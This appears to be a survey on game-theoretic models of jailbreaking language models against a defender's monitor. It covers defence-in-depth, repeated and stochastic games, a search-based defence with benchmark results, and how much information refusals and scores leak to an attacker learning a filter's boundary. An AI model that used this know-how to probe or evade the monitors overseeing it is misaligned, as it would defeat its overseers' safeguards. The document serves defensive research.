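# Game-theoretic models of red-teaming and jailbreaking with a monitor that scores each response

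## Red-teaming, monitors and the game theory needed to model them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. It can produce text that its developer does not want to give to everyone who asks, so developers train their models to refuse some requests and put filters around them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". This definition includes failed attempts. Counting how often a system fails requires a narrower definition, so from here on a jailbreak means an input, or a series of inputs, that makes the model give output its safeguards exist to prevent.

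The attacker is whoever tries to obtain that output. The defender runs the model under attack (the target model) and its safeguards, and decides what reaches the user. A red-teamer plays the attacker with the defender's permission, to find flaws before someone else does. Red-teamers may be hired experts, outsiders paid a bounty for each flaw they report, or programs. NIST describes an automated arrangement in which one model proposes an attempt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer so that the next attempt can improve on the last, all without human involvement. This judge is part of the attacker's system. All these tests may understate what a person with more time, money or luck could find. Their results also date quickly, since a new attack or an updated model can overturn them.

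### The layers of a deployed system

A request to a commercial chatbot usually has to get past several safeguards. The developer has given the target model safety training, so it tends to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, are models used only to sort text into harmful and harmless. They may read the user's message, the reply, or both, and can stop the exchange. The company also keeps logs, reviews suspicious accounts and bans some of them. It can also check identities or cap the number of queries. An attacker's query budget is the number of attempts the attacker can make or afford.

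A monitor is any scorer that the defender runs over prompts, responses or whole histories. A monitor is stateful if its score for the current message also depends on earlier messages, sessions or accounts.

Engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. Stacking helps only if the layers have different weaknesses. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful exchange in ten. If the misses are independent, one harmful exchange in a thousand gets through. If all three layers miss the same exchanges, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add no protection. NIST warns that detection systems may fail together with the models they monitor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers were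 increasingly deploying layered systems by February 2026, but attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

### Why attempts are not independent

Suppose a recipe website has an assistant that answers only questions about cooking. A user asks which wine to drink with a mushroom risotto, and the assistant replies that it can help only with cooking. The user then asks which wine to put in the risotto, gets a name, and buys one bottle to cook with and another to drink.

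A refusal takes a user only a few seconds and shows them something about where the line is, which they can use to choose their next question. An attacker who chooses each attempt in light of earlier replies is called adaptive. If every attempt had the same 2 per cent chance of success whatever came before, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. An attacker who learns from refusals may do better than that, while a defender who learns from the attempts and closes the account after the fifth prevents the other 45. The formula can therefore underestimate or overestimate the attacker's chance of success, and a single success rate per attempt isn't enough to tell which.

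Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, argue that jailbreaking rarely happens in a single exchange. They point out that a reply that steers the conversation somewhere safer looks harmless when the model gives it, but keeps the conversation going and may provide material for a follow-up that a flat refusal would not have. Judging such a reply requires looking at least one move ahead, which game theory has the tools to do.

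### Payoffs, equilibrium and commitment

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Han and Zhu's model is an example, since a jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. These payoffs are easy to work with, but under them a chatbot that refuses everything plays perfectly. A real defender loses something by turning away an honest user, and the attacker gains nothing from it, so a more realistic game is non-zero-sum.

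Here is a small non-zero-sum game with invented numbers. The defender can have a person review a conversation before the reply goes out. A review lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and always catches a jailbreak; a missed jailbreak lowers it by 4. The attacker gains 1 from a jailbreak and loses 1 if caught.

| | Defender reviews | Defender does not review |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries** | attacker −1, defender −1 | attacker +1, defender −4 |
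| **Attacker refrains** | attacker 0, defender −1 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always reviews, the attacker stays away. The defender then has no reason to review and stops, and the attacker comes back. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone, and this game has one only in mixed strategies, where the players randomise. In equilibrium, the defender reviews half of all conversations, so an attempt is worth ½(−1) + ½(+1) = 0 to the attacker, the same as refraining. The attacker tries in one conversation out of four, so the defender loses ¼ × 4 = 1 on average by skipping the review, the same as by doing it. On average, the defender loses 1 per conversation and the attacker breaks even.

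The defender can do better by moving first, as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy and the other player sees the commitment and responds. If the defender publicly and credibly commits to reviewing slightly more than half of all conversations, an attempt has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker refrains. The defender's expected loss then falls from 1 to a little over ½ per conversation, all of it from reviewing. The commitment must be credible because the defender would prefer to stop reviewing once the attacker refrains, and an attacker who expects that will return. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) considers the Stackelberg form especially suited to security because defenders often put a configuration in place before any attacker acts.

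Papers on language models disagree about which player leads. In Han and Zhu's game, the defender commits to a single reply in each round, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. Both games describe the same alternating conversation but start and end at different points in it. A game that ends with the defender's answer cannot model what the attacker might learn from that answer.

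### Repeated games and what the players observe

Economists have a standard model that puts the learning back, the repeated game. In this model, as *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes it, the same players play the same stage game in every period. Each player's history records its own past actions and the signals it has received, and a strategy assigns a choice, possibly a random one, to every history. A payoff *t* periods from now has weight δ to the power *t*, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. A player with δ near 1 is patient, as an attacker with many spare accounts and no deadline probably is.

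What the players observe after each round is called the monitoring structure. (This has nothing to do with a monitor in the sense of a safety classifier. The two fields simply picked the same word.) There are three cases:

- Under **perfect monitoring** everyone sees exactly what everyone else did, as in chess.
- Under **public monitoring** everyone sees the same signal, which may be a poor guide to what the others did. Wolitzky's example comes from Green and Porter's work of 1984: several firms each decide how much to produce and then observe one market price, which also moves with demand, so a low price might mean that a rival flooded the market or that customers stayed at home.
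- **Private monitoring** is the general case, in which players may see different things. In Stigler's example of 1964 each firm sets its own price and observes only its own sales.

A conversation with a chatbot has both public and private signals. The attacker and the defender both see the prompt and the reply, but only the defender sees a score that goes into its log, and only the attacker sees the rating that its judge gives to the reply.

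The quality of the signal can matter more than patience does. Wolitzky works through a partnership in which two people each choose to work or to shirk. If both work, each gets 2; if both shirk, each gets 0; a lone shirker gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Neither sees the other's effort, only whether the project went well, which happens with probability *p* if both worked and with a lower probability *q* if one of them shirked. To keep each other honest they must sometimes abandon the partnership after a bad result, even though a bad result is sometimes just bad luck. Among arrangements in which both always act alike, the best either can get is

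2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, that comes to about 1.67. Once the partners are patient enough for the threat to work (here, δ of at least ⅔), more patience does not raise the figure, because what they lose depends only on how well the signal separates work from shirking. A defender who bans accounts based on a noisy score has a similar problem, because some of the people punished will have done nothing wrong.

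Private monitoring is much harder to analyse than public monitoring. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty to the lack of common information. Without a public signal, the players have no shared record from which to start each round, so each has to guess what the other has seen and what the other believes about the first player's observations. These guesses accumulate from round to round.

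Only part of this theory carries over, because economists mostly use repeated games to ask when the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation, and an attacker and a defender have little to cooperate about. Two of the extensions on Wolitzky's list seem to fit better. The first is repeated games in which a player has lasting private information, such as the threshold at which a monitor blocks a reply, and can reveal or conceal it over time. The second is stochastic games, in which the players' actions change the situation they face later, as a ban does.

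### Where the framing comes from

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in security and therefore the first to be attacked. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. The game is not zero-sum, because the classifier loses when it blocks a legitimate message but the adversary gains nothing. Every change to a message has a cost for the adversary, which also won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. In tests on spam, a filter designed to anticipate the adversary's best reply could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

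Dalvi and colleagues mainly studied a single move by each side, rather than equilibria, and assumed that each side knew all the other's parameters. They considered an equilibrium generally infeasible to compute. The concept also assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic, and they wrote that standard game theory gives no guidance against any other opponent.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker sends messages and observes only whether the filter flags them. Finding one acceptable message that gets through is much easier than mapping the whole filter. For one common class of filters, Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given word affects the verdict at all can be computationally intractable. They also proved that, if all word changes count equally, the attacker needs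 only a manageable number of queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Work on network intrusion added uncertainty about the opponent's type. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), an administrator must classify an intruder as a strategic spy or a naive spammer, and the spy's equilibrium strategy is related to how the spammers behave. A company monitoring a chatbot has a similar problem, since it must distinguish strategic attackers from curious or clumsy users.

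Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) set a red team against a blue team over several rounds of dialogue in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. To their knowledge, this was the first game-theoretic treatment of red-teaming language models.

None of these earlier models quite fits a chatbot with a monitor behind it. In the economists' models, the partners want the partnership to last. Lowd and Meek's filter stays the same however many queries it receives. Han and Zhu give both players the full history, which rules out a score that only the defender can read. In a deployed system, the attacker learns from each reply, the defender may learn from each attempt, and the two often see different signals. A model of such a system has to explain how the score given after one response changes what the attacker and the defender do next.

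## The interaction written as a repeated game with a score after each response

Such a model starts with the order of play. Round *t* of a conversation with a monitored chatbot goes like this:

1. The user sends a prompt, *x*ₜ.
2. The target model drafts a response, *d*ₜ, which the user has not yet seen.
3. The monitor gives the draft a score, *m*ₜ, between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The score may also depend on the prompt and on earlier rounds.
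4. The defender chooses an action, *a*ₜ: release the draft, refuse, rewrite the draft, or ban the account.
5. The user receives the output, *y*ₜ, which is the draft, a refusal, a rewritten answer or a notice that the account is closed.
6. Each side adds what it has seen to its own record, and the next round begins unless something has ended the game.

The order of these steps varies slightly in real systems. For instance, a monitor that reads only prompts runs before the target model drafts a response. The target model and the monitor have no payoffs, so neither is a player. The target model turns prompts into drafts, and the monitor turns drafts into scores, with some randomness in the process.

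### Records, types and payoffs

After a few rounds, the defender has a record of every prompt, draft, score, action and output, while the user has only the prompts and outputs. The user can usually work out the defender's action from the output, but not always. A refusal may come from the target model's training or from the defender replacing a harmful draft, and the two can read exactly alike. Similarly, a draft that the defender has rewritten well looks like an ordinary answer.

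The state, *s*ₜ, is everything that affects what can happen next: the conversation so far, the monitor's settings, whether the account is still open, and what sort of person is using the account. Zhu sets up security games in general this way, with one function for how the state changes and another for what each player observes.

A question about which cleaning products one should never mix may come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to mix them. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models this ambiguity by giving each interaction a hidden type, ω, which is either benign or malicious. The user knows the type but the defender doesn't, and both types can send the same prompts. A defender could estimate the share of malicious users, say one in a thousand, and choose the responses that do best on average. La Malfa and colleagues mostly use a harsher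 standard, under which the defender must be safe against every malicious type and its helpfulness is judged by the worst result across the benign types. They point out that an attacker can aim for a case that the defender misses only rarely.

For the payoffs, let *G* equal 1 if the user ended up with output that the safeguards exist to prevent, and 0 otherwise. *G* belongs to the whole exchange because several replies can each be harmless and still add up to something harmful. A plausible payoff for a malicious user who stops after τ rounds is

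*U*(attacker) = *V* · *G* − *c* · τ − *K* · *B*,

where *V* is the worth of a success, *c* the cost of one prompt and *K* the cost of losing the account, with *B* equal to 1 if the defender bans it. The defender's payoff depends on who was typing:

*U*(defender) = −*L* · *G* with a malicious user,

*U*(defender) = *h* · (useful answers) − *w* · (wrong refusals) with a benign one.

A wrongful ban can count as many wrong refusals. Reducing jailbreaks can also increase wrong refusals. Suppose that one user in a thousand is malicious, and that a stricter monitor would cut the attacker's chance of success from 20 to 10 per cent but wrongly refuse one more benign user in a hundred. Per thousand users, the stricter setting prevents a tenth of a jailbreak and adds about ten wrong refusals. Leaving aside the lost value of the answers themselves, it is better only if a jailbreak harms the defender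 more than about a hundred wrong refusals do.

La Malfa and colleagues prove that without the benign half of the payoff, refusing every request is an equilibrium strategy, provided that refusals alone can never complete a harmful exchange. They therefore look for the defender with the best worst-case helpfulness among those that never let a harmful exchange through. Adding a penalty *w* for wrong refusals addresses the same problem less strictly, since a defender that weighs penalties will accept some jailbreaks if the useful answers are worth enough.

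The exchange stops when the defender bans the account, the attacker uses up the query budget, or the attacker decides to leave. An attacker normally leaves because a reply looks like a success. But the payoff depends on *G*, which the attacker doesn't see. Depending on how demanding they are, attackers may leave with worthless text or keep using up queries after getting what they came for.

### Public states and private signals

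Shapley (1953) introduced games with a changing state in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. In each round, the players choose actions and collect a reward that depends on the state and the actions. The game then moves to a new state drawn at random from a distribution that also depends on both. A ban fits this model as an absorbing state, which is Sorin's term in *Classification and Basic Tools* for a state that the game cannot leave.

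If both players know the current state, they can break a long zero-sum game into a series of one-round games. Sorin gives the recursion, which in the notation used here is

*v*(*s*) = val [ λ · (reward now) + (1 − λ) · (expected *v* of the next state) ].

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the present round counts, and "val" is the payoff that each player can hold the other to in the one-round game inside the brackets. A player who knows *v* for every state can ignore how the game reached the current one. Shapley's existence proof covered two-player zero-sum games. Fink later extended it to games with more players and payoffs that need not sum to zero, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. The extension is useful here because a defender who cares about benign users is not in a zero-sum game.

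Sorin notes that the usual recursion is no longer available if even one player doesn't know the state. This is a problem here because a chatbot's user doesn't know the monitor's settings, and the defender doesn't know the user's type.

Mertens, Sorin and Zamir (2015) developed the more general theory of repeated games needed here, in a book based on working papers from 1994. *On values of repeated games with signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2014) sets out its basic model. After each stage, a random draw produces a new state and two signals, one for each player. Both players act at once in this model, so fitting a chatbot into it requires splitting each round in two and giving only one player a real choice in each half. The attacker's signal is then the output *y*ₜ, and the defender's is the prompt, the draft and the score.

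A zero-sum game has a value if the most that one player can guarantee equals the least that the other can hold them to. Gimbert and colleagues prove that a value always exists, whatever signals the players receive, when the payoff is the highest score in any single round. This payoff suits an attacker who needs only one success, provided that failed attempts carry no penalty. The model also assumes that the defender's loss exactly equals the attacker's gain.

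If the payoff instead depends on the long run, the game may not have a value. Gimbert and colleagues give a small example in which one player sees everything and the other sees nothing. The uninformed player can guarantee no more than −1/2, while the informed player cannot keep that player's payoff below −1/6, so no single number describes what the game is worth. Their theorems also require a finite set of actions. A chatbot with a length limit meets this condition because it allows only finitely many prompts, but there are far too many to list.

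### Three scorers

Like the monitor, the attacker's judge gives a numerical score, written *j*ₜ. The judge may be a program or the attacker's own reading of the response. Whoever counts jailbreaks afterwards needs a third score, the evaluator's grade, which is an attempt to measure *G*.

| Scorer | What it is applied to | Does the attacker see it? | Does the defender see it? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
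| Defender's monitor (*m*) | Prompt, draft, sometimes earlier rounds | No, unless the defender shows it; only its effect on the output | Yes, before the output goes out | What the user receives |
| Attacker's judge (*j*) | Output the attacker received | Yes | No, except perhaps afterwards in an authorised test | The next prompt, or whether to stop |
| Evaluator's grade (*G*) | Finished exchange, sometimes with the drafts | Not during play | Not during play | Whether the attempt counts as a success |

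In a real attack there may be no evaluator, and then nobody ever learns *G* with confidence.

These scores can disagree in ordinary cases. If the target model drafts something harmful and the defender blocks it, the monitor's score is high, but the attacker's judge receives only a refusal and records a failure. An evaluator testing the whole system also records a failure, while one testing only the target model records a success because the model wrote the harmful text. If the target model produces confident instructions that don't work, the attacker's judge may count them as a success, but an expert evaluator would not.

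A test that uses one scorer in two roles can give wrong results because of its design. If the evaluator grades responses with the monitor's verdicts, and the defender blocks everything the monitor flags, the measured number of jailbreaks is zero no matter how many the monitor missed. If the evaluator uses the attacker's judge instead, the test counts every attack that the judge scored as a success, including any that actually failed.

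La Malfa and colleagues use a judge with separate categories for successful attacks, successful defences and "defanged" attempts, so that the defender gets no credit when the attacker spoils its own attempt.

### Three prompts and two tries

A toy example shows how much the signal after a failed attempt matters. The attacker has two tries to find the one prompt that works among three equally likely candidates. The state includes which prompt works, but the attacker doesn't know it.

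Start with a defender who returns a bare success or failure. Write *W*(*n*, *k*) for the attacker's chance of success with *n* tries and *k* candidates left. The next try works with probability 1/*k*, and a failure removes one candidate, so

*W*(*n*, *k*) = 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) · *W*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1).

With one try and two candidates left, the chance is 1/2. With two tries and three candidates, it is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

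The feedback barely helps the attacker. An attacker who sent two different prompts without reading either reply would also succeed with probability 2/3. The only benefit of reading the first reply is that the attacker can skip the second query if the first prompt works.

The prompts and the budget can stay the same while the signal after a failure changes:

- **The failure also reveals the right prompt.** Perhaps the attacker can see a detailed score, or the wording of the refusal gives it away. The second try always works, and the chance of success is 1.
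- **The failure brings a ban.** The attacker gets one try, and the chance is 1/3.
- **The failure looks like a success and the attacker believes it.** The attacker leaves after one try, and the chance is again 1/3.

The target model has the same weakness in every case. Someone who tested each prompt separately would find that one in three works, but could not tell a system that always fails from one that resists attack two times out of three.

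A ban and a convincing fake both give 1/3, but only a banned attacker knows that the prompt failed. That attacker can come back with a second account, if one is cheap enough, which restores the 2/3. After a fake, the attacker's judge has recorded a success that the evaluator grades as a failure, so the attacker has no reason to come back until they discover the mistake. An attacker who distrusts every apparent success uses both tries, which also restores the 2/3.

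### Han and Zhu's game tree

Han and Zhu model this kind of exchange as a tree. The root is the attacker's opening prompt. Each branch is a move, either a reply by the defender or a new prompt by the attacker, and each node represents the history that leads to it. A path ends in a jailbreak, a safe conversation or a block, and only a jailbreak has a non-zero payoff.

Han and Zhu solve the tree by backward induction, starting at the end. The value of a final node is its payoff. One step earlier, the defender works out which prompt the attacker would send after each possible reply, then picks the reply that leads to the best result. Repeating this back to the root gives what Han and Zhu call a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the players' choices remain optimal from every point in the tree, including points the game would never reach if both played well.

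A redirecting reply may give the attacker material for a follow-up. Backward induction starts at the point where that follow-up has arrived. The defender can answer it and lose 1, or refuse and lose nothing, so the defender refuses and the node is worth 0. The attacker therefore gains nothing by sending the follow-up, and redirecting is worth 0, the same as refusing at the outset. Redirecting is worse than refusing only if the defender will later make a mistake.

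Because refusing doesn't lower the defender's payoff, the exact equilibrium of the whole tree contains no jailbreaks. Han and Zhu in effect accept this, since they classify any jailbreak that does occur as a defender error. The defender would face a harder choice only if refusing lowered its payoff or its monitor were sometimes wrong.

The term "Stackelberg" is also less informative here than in the review game, because committing to one reply at a time is just taking turns. Since every move is visible, ordinary backward induction gives the solution, and no rule binds the defender in later rounds.

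Nobody can write out the full tree, because there are far too many prompts. Han and Zhu therefore settle for a local test. Take the current history and let *v* be 1 if it produced a jailbreak and 0 if not. Then sample nearby variations that the attacker might have tried, and let *v̄* be the average share of them that succeed. The history is in a local ε-equilibrium if *v* is 0 and

*v̄* ≤ *v* + ε

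for some tolerance ε. If 40 of 100 nearby variations would succeed, the condition holds only with ε of at least 0.4. Han and Zhu call this fragile safety: the defender got lucky with the prompt that actually came. If one in 100 would succeed, ε can be as low as 0.01, and they regard the neighbourhood as safe.

The average is an odd choice for this purpose because an attacker needs only one profitable deviation, whereas an ordinary equilibrium rules out all of them. If each variation independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A small ε is therefore much less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying than against one who tries a single nearby variation at random.

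### The search-based defence and its results

Han and Zhu use this idea in a defence called the Purple Agent, which simulates an attacker to protect the model. The name combines red and blue, the colours security teams use for attackers and defenders. The agent explores prompts using rapidly-exploring random trees, a method from robot motion planning that grows a tree of possibilities outwards from a starting point. At each step, it proposes a prompt, labels the target model's response and uses the label to decide where to grow the tree next.

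The defence keeps two lists of prompts. The first holds prompts that have actually produced a jailbreak. The second holds prompts that the Purple Agent finds by simulation. After each safe or redirecting reply, the agent simulates several follow-ups, sends them to the target model and stores any that would have produced a jailbreak. This requires extra queries to the target model after every such reply. When a new prompt arrives, the agent measures how close it is in meaning to each entry on both lists and blocks it if it is too close to any of them.

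Han and Zhu tested the defence on four target models with a budget of 100 queries, against a plain search and a guided search that uses trial runs to favour promising branches. The figures are successful attempts per 100 queries, averaged over five runs.

| Target model | Plain search, undefended | Plain search, defended | Guided search, undefended | Guided search, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
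| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence lowered the average every time, but by very different amounts. It cut the guided search's successes by about 62 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and about 20 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B. Results on Llama varied too much between runs to determine the size of the effect from only five runs.

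The defence also became less effective against the guided search as the query budget grew. On DeepSeek-V3, it cut the guided search's successes by about 71 per cent at 50 queries, 62 per cent at 100 and 50 per cent at 200. It cut the plain search's successes by 75 to 80 per cent at all three budgets. An attacker that makes better use of its feedback seems to overcome the defence more often as it gets more queries, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model with five runs per setting.

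The table counts successful prompts. At 200 queries on DeepSeek-V3, the guided search still succeeded 39.4 times on average, down from 79.0, so the reduction may only delay an attacker who needs a single piece of forbidden output.

Han and Zhu's algorithm uses a single label, "jailbreak", to steer the attacker's search, to decide what goes on the defender's list and to grade the results. But a defender who could reliably apply that label before a response went out would not need a list, because it could withhold the response. The list makes sense only if the label arrives late, perhaps from a slow reviewer, or if the defender's scorer is worse than the evaluator's. The experiments include neither a delay nor a difference in quality between the scorers.

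The test also favours the defence because the Purple Agent rehearses with the same family of search methods that it then faces, and its attacking and defending parts share one history and one search tree. An attacker that searches differently would be a harder test. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as evidence that the defence leaves ordinary use mostly unaffected, but they report no refusal rate for harmless prompts.

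### When the attacker cannot see the score

Han and Zhu assume perfect information, so each player knows every earlier move. This assumption is reasonable for the visible conversation, but not for information that only one side has, such as the monitor's score or the user's type.

Suppose the defender refuses whenever the score is above 0.5. A prompt that scored 0.55 and one that scored 0.95 then get the same refusal. The attacker could tell how close each attempt came if the score were public, but when it is hidden, the two histories look identical. They belong to a single information set, so the attacker must follow the same strategy for the next move after either one. Backward induction alone can't find the best next prompt, because that depends on how likely each history is, which in turn depends on how the defender has been playing.

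The attacker therefore has to carry a belief from round to round. Suppose it initially believes that the monitor is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and that a strict monitor leads to refusals for 90 per cent of borderline prompts and a lenient one for 30 per cent. After one refusal, the probability that the monitor is strict rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The attacker bases its next choice on this updated belief, much as it would have used the state if it had known it.

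*Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) solves one class of these games, in which the defender knows everything and the attacker may know only part. It proves that the game has a value and gives a way to compute it, using a belief based on the players' common information in place of the state. The defender's equilibrium action depends on both that belief and the defender's private information.

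The attacker's belief matters to the defender because acting on private information reveals some of it. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) studies similar games, in which the fully informed player's actions affect what the other player observes and therefore believes. A defender who refuses exactly when the score passes 0.5 reveals with every reply whether the score passed 0.5, provided that the attacker knows the rule and can tell whether a refusal came from the defender.

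In the three-prompt example, if a visible score would identify the right prompt after a failure, the attacker always succeeds. Hiding the score lowers the chance of success to 2/3.

A deployed chatbot's game is harder to solve than these solved games because only the defender knows the score and only the user knows the type. *CoER* (2026) has a game with some of this structure, although its attacker hides text in the tool results an AI agent receives. Neither side sees the full state, and the defender's instructions and reasoning stay private. However, both histories reset between runs, so the game cannot represent a ban or suspicion that builds up over several sessions.

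La Malfa and colleagues do include the user's hidden type, but their attacker sees every prompt and response. One of their defenders keeps a running summary of the conversation and uses it to decide whether an answer is safe. A fixed rule computes the summary from the visible conversation, so an attacker who knows the rule can compute it too. To keep a score private from such an attacker, a defender has to add randomness or use something the user never receives, such as the draft.

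## What each score tells the attacker

How fast an attacker learns from a monitored chatbot's replies depends on how many possibilities each reply rules out.

Suppose an attacker has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) candidate prompts, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If a reply shows only success or failure, each failure removes one candidate, and the attacker needs about 524,000 tries on average. If each reply also shows which half of the remaining candidates contains the working prompt, the first reply leaves 524,288 candidates, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one. If each reply narrows the field to a quarter, ten replies are enough.

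A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one candidate out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, so an attacker who gets one bit per reply needs 20 replies, and one who gets two bits needs ten. A reply that reveals only success or failure carries about 0.00002 bits on average at the start, because it is almost certain to be "failure".

An attacker rarely thinks all candidates are equally likely at the start. Entropy, *H*, measures the uncertainty in an uneven set of guesses and is the sum of *p* · log₂(1/*p*) over all the candidates. According to *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021), Shannon showed that about *H* + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough on average if the questioner may ask anything. Suppose the attacker divides half of the probability evenly among 16 favourites and the other half evenly among the rest. The entropy falls from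 20 bits to 13, so about 14 questions are enough on average.

An attacker can seldom halve the candidates so neatly with real prompts. A player of twenty questions can ask about any group of candidates at once, but the reply to a prompt is mostly about that prompt. It tells the attacker about other prompts only insofar as the system treats similar prompts alike. If the attacker could see a numerical score, it could search instead of guessing blindly, by keeping whichever failed attempt came closer and revising it again. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, although most of those bits may be irrelevant to what the attacker wants to know. The attacker's own judge sees only the reply, so it can't add information about the defender's system that the reply doesn't already contain.

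### Replies that are only partly informative

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. In the earlier example of a monitor that is either strict or lenient (refusals for 90 or 30 per cent of borderline prompts), the attacker starts at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. A refusal raises the probability of "strict" to 0.75, which leaves 0.81 bits. An answer lowers it to 0.125, which leaves 0.54 bits. Refusals come 60 per cent of the time, so the average uncertainty after one reply is 0.70 bits, and the reply has removed 0.30. In symbols, with *Z* for the reply and *T* for the hidden property,

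*I*(*Z*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains after seeing *Z*. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty that was there to begin with, so no reply can reveal more than one bit about a yes-or-no property, however long it is.

Suppose that, in the search through the million candidates, each one-bit answer is wrong 11 per cent of the time. Information theorists treat this as a noisy channel. The channel's capacity is the most mutual information that one use of it can provide under any choice of inputs. For a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability *p*, the capacity is 1 − *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of an event with probability *p*. At 11 per cent, the capacity is almost exactly half a bit, so finding the right candidate takes about 20/0.5 = 40 answers instead of 20. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022)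 makes the analogy explicit by treating the position of the right candidate as the message and each query as one use of the channel.

The figure of 40 excludes the extra answers needed to limit the chance of error. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, show that the number of answers a noisy search needs is the number of bits required divided by the capacity, plus a term that grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result. For a 0.1 per cent chance of error, their formula adds about eight answers to the 40, though it is exact only in the limit of very long lists.

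A chatbot's refusals probably err more often in one direction than the other. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the result to this case, where the number of answers needed is again the number of bits needed divided by the channel's capacity. If the answers are as unreliable as the refusals in the strict-or-lenient example, the capacity is about 0.30 bits per answer, so 20 bits would take about 67 answers.

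All of these results assume that the monitor's error is independent each time it scores a response. The assumption fails if the monitor always misjudges the same prompt in the same way.

### Learning a filter's boundary

Even without a visible score, an attacker can sometimes search using only the verdicts, flagged or unflagged. Lowd and Meek showed when this is possible for spam filters. The attacker starts with one flagged and one unflagged message, can query any others, and incurs a penalty for every departure from the message it would ideally send. It succeeds if it finds an unflagged message with the lowest possible penalty, or close to it, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features (as a fixed power of that number, rather than doubling with each added feature).

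Many spam filters are linear: they add up a weight for each feature and flag the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker can measure each weight by repeated halving, much as in the million-candidate example, and each query adds about one bit of precision. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can then come within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost.

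This method doesn't work on words, because each word is either present or absent. A word with a small weight changes the verdict only when the other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be as hard as the subset-sum problem, which requires picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Mapping the whole filter can therefore be intractable, even though it is easy to find an unflagged message that needs few changes.

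For some filters, even finding the attacker's best message that passes is impractical. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes only two messages, and the attacker already has the worse one. A "flagged" verdict reveals almost nothing about the other, so the attacker has to get lucky or try an exponential number of messages.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with three lists of words available to the attacker. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and the worst case took nearly 6.5 million. In every setting, the median result needed at most 17 per cent more changes than the best possible message. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs on one filter and 28 per cent on the other that could not start because no change to the message body affected the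 verdict. The algorithm was easy to analyse but inefficient, and Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker with some knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer queries. They left open what happens if the filter is noisy or changes over time.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to filters for which either the flagged or the unflagged region has no dents or holes. The attacker again needs only polynomially many queries and does not have to reconstruct the boundary.

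*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that an attacker needs many queries if the filter's boundary has high entropy, which means that the hidden training data and the random choices made in training could have produced many different boundaries. But that attacker must find a single way of altering inputs that causes errors on at least half as much of the data as a fully informed attacker could. An attacker needs to know much less about a filter to fool it on one message than to fool it on most messages.

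### Measuring the leak in language models

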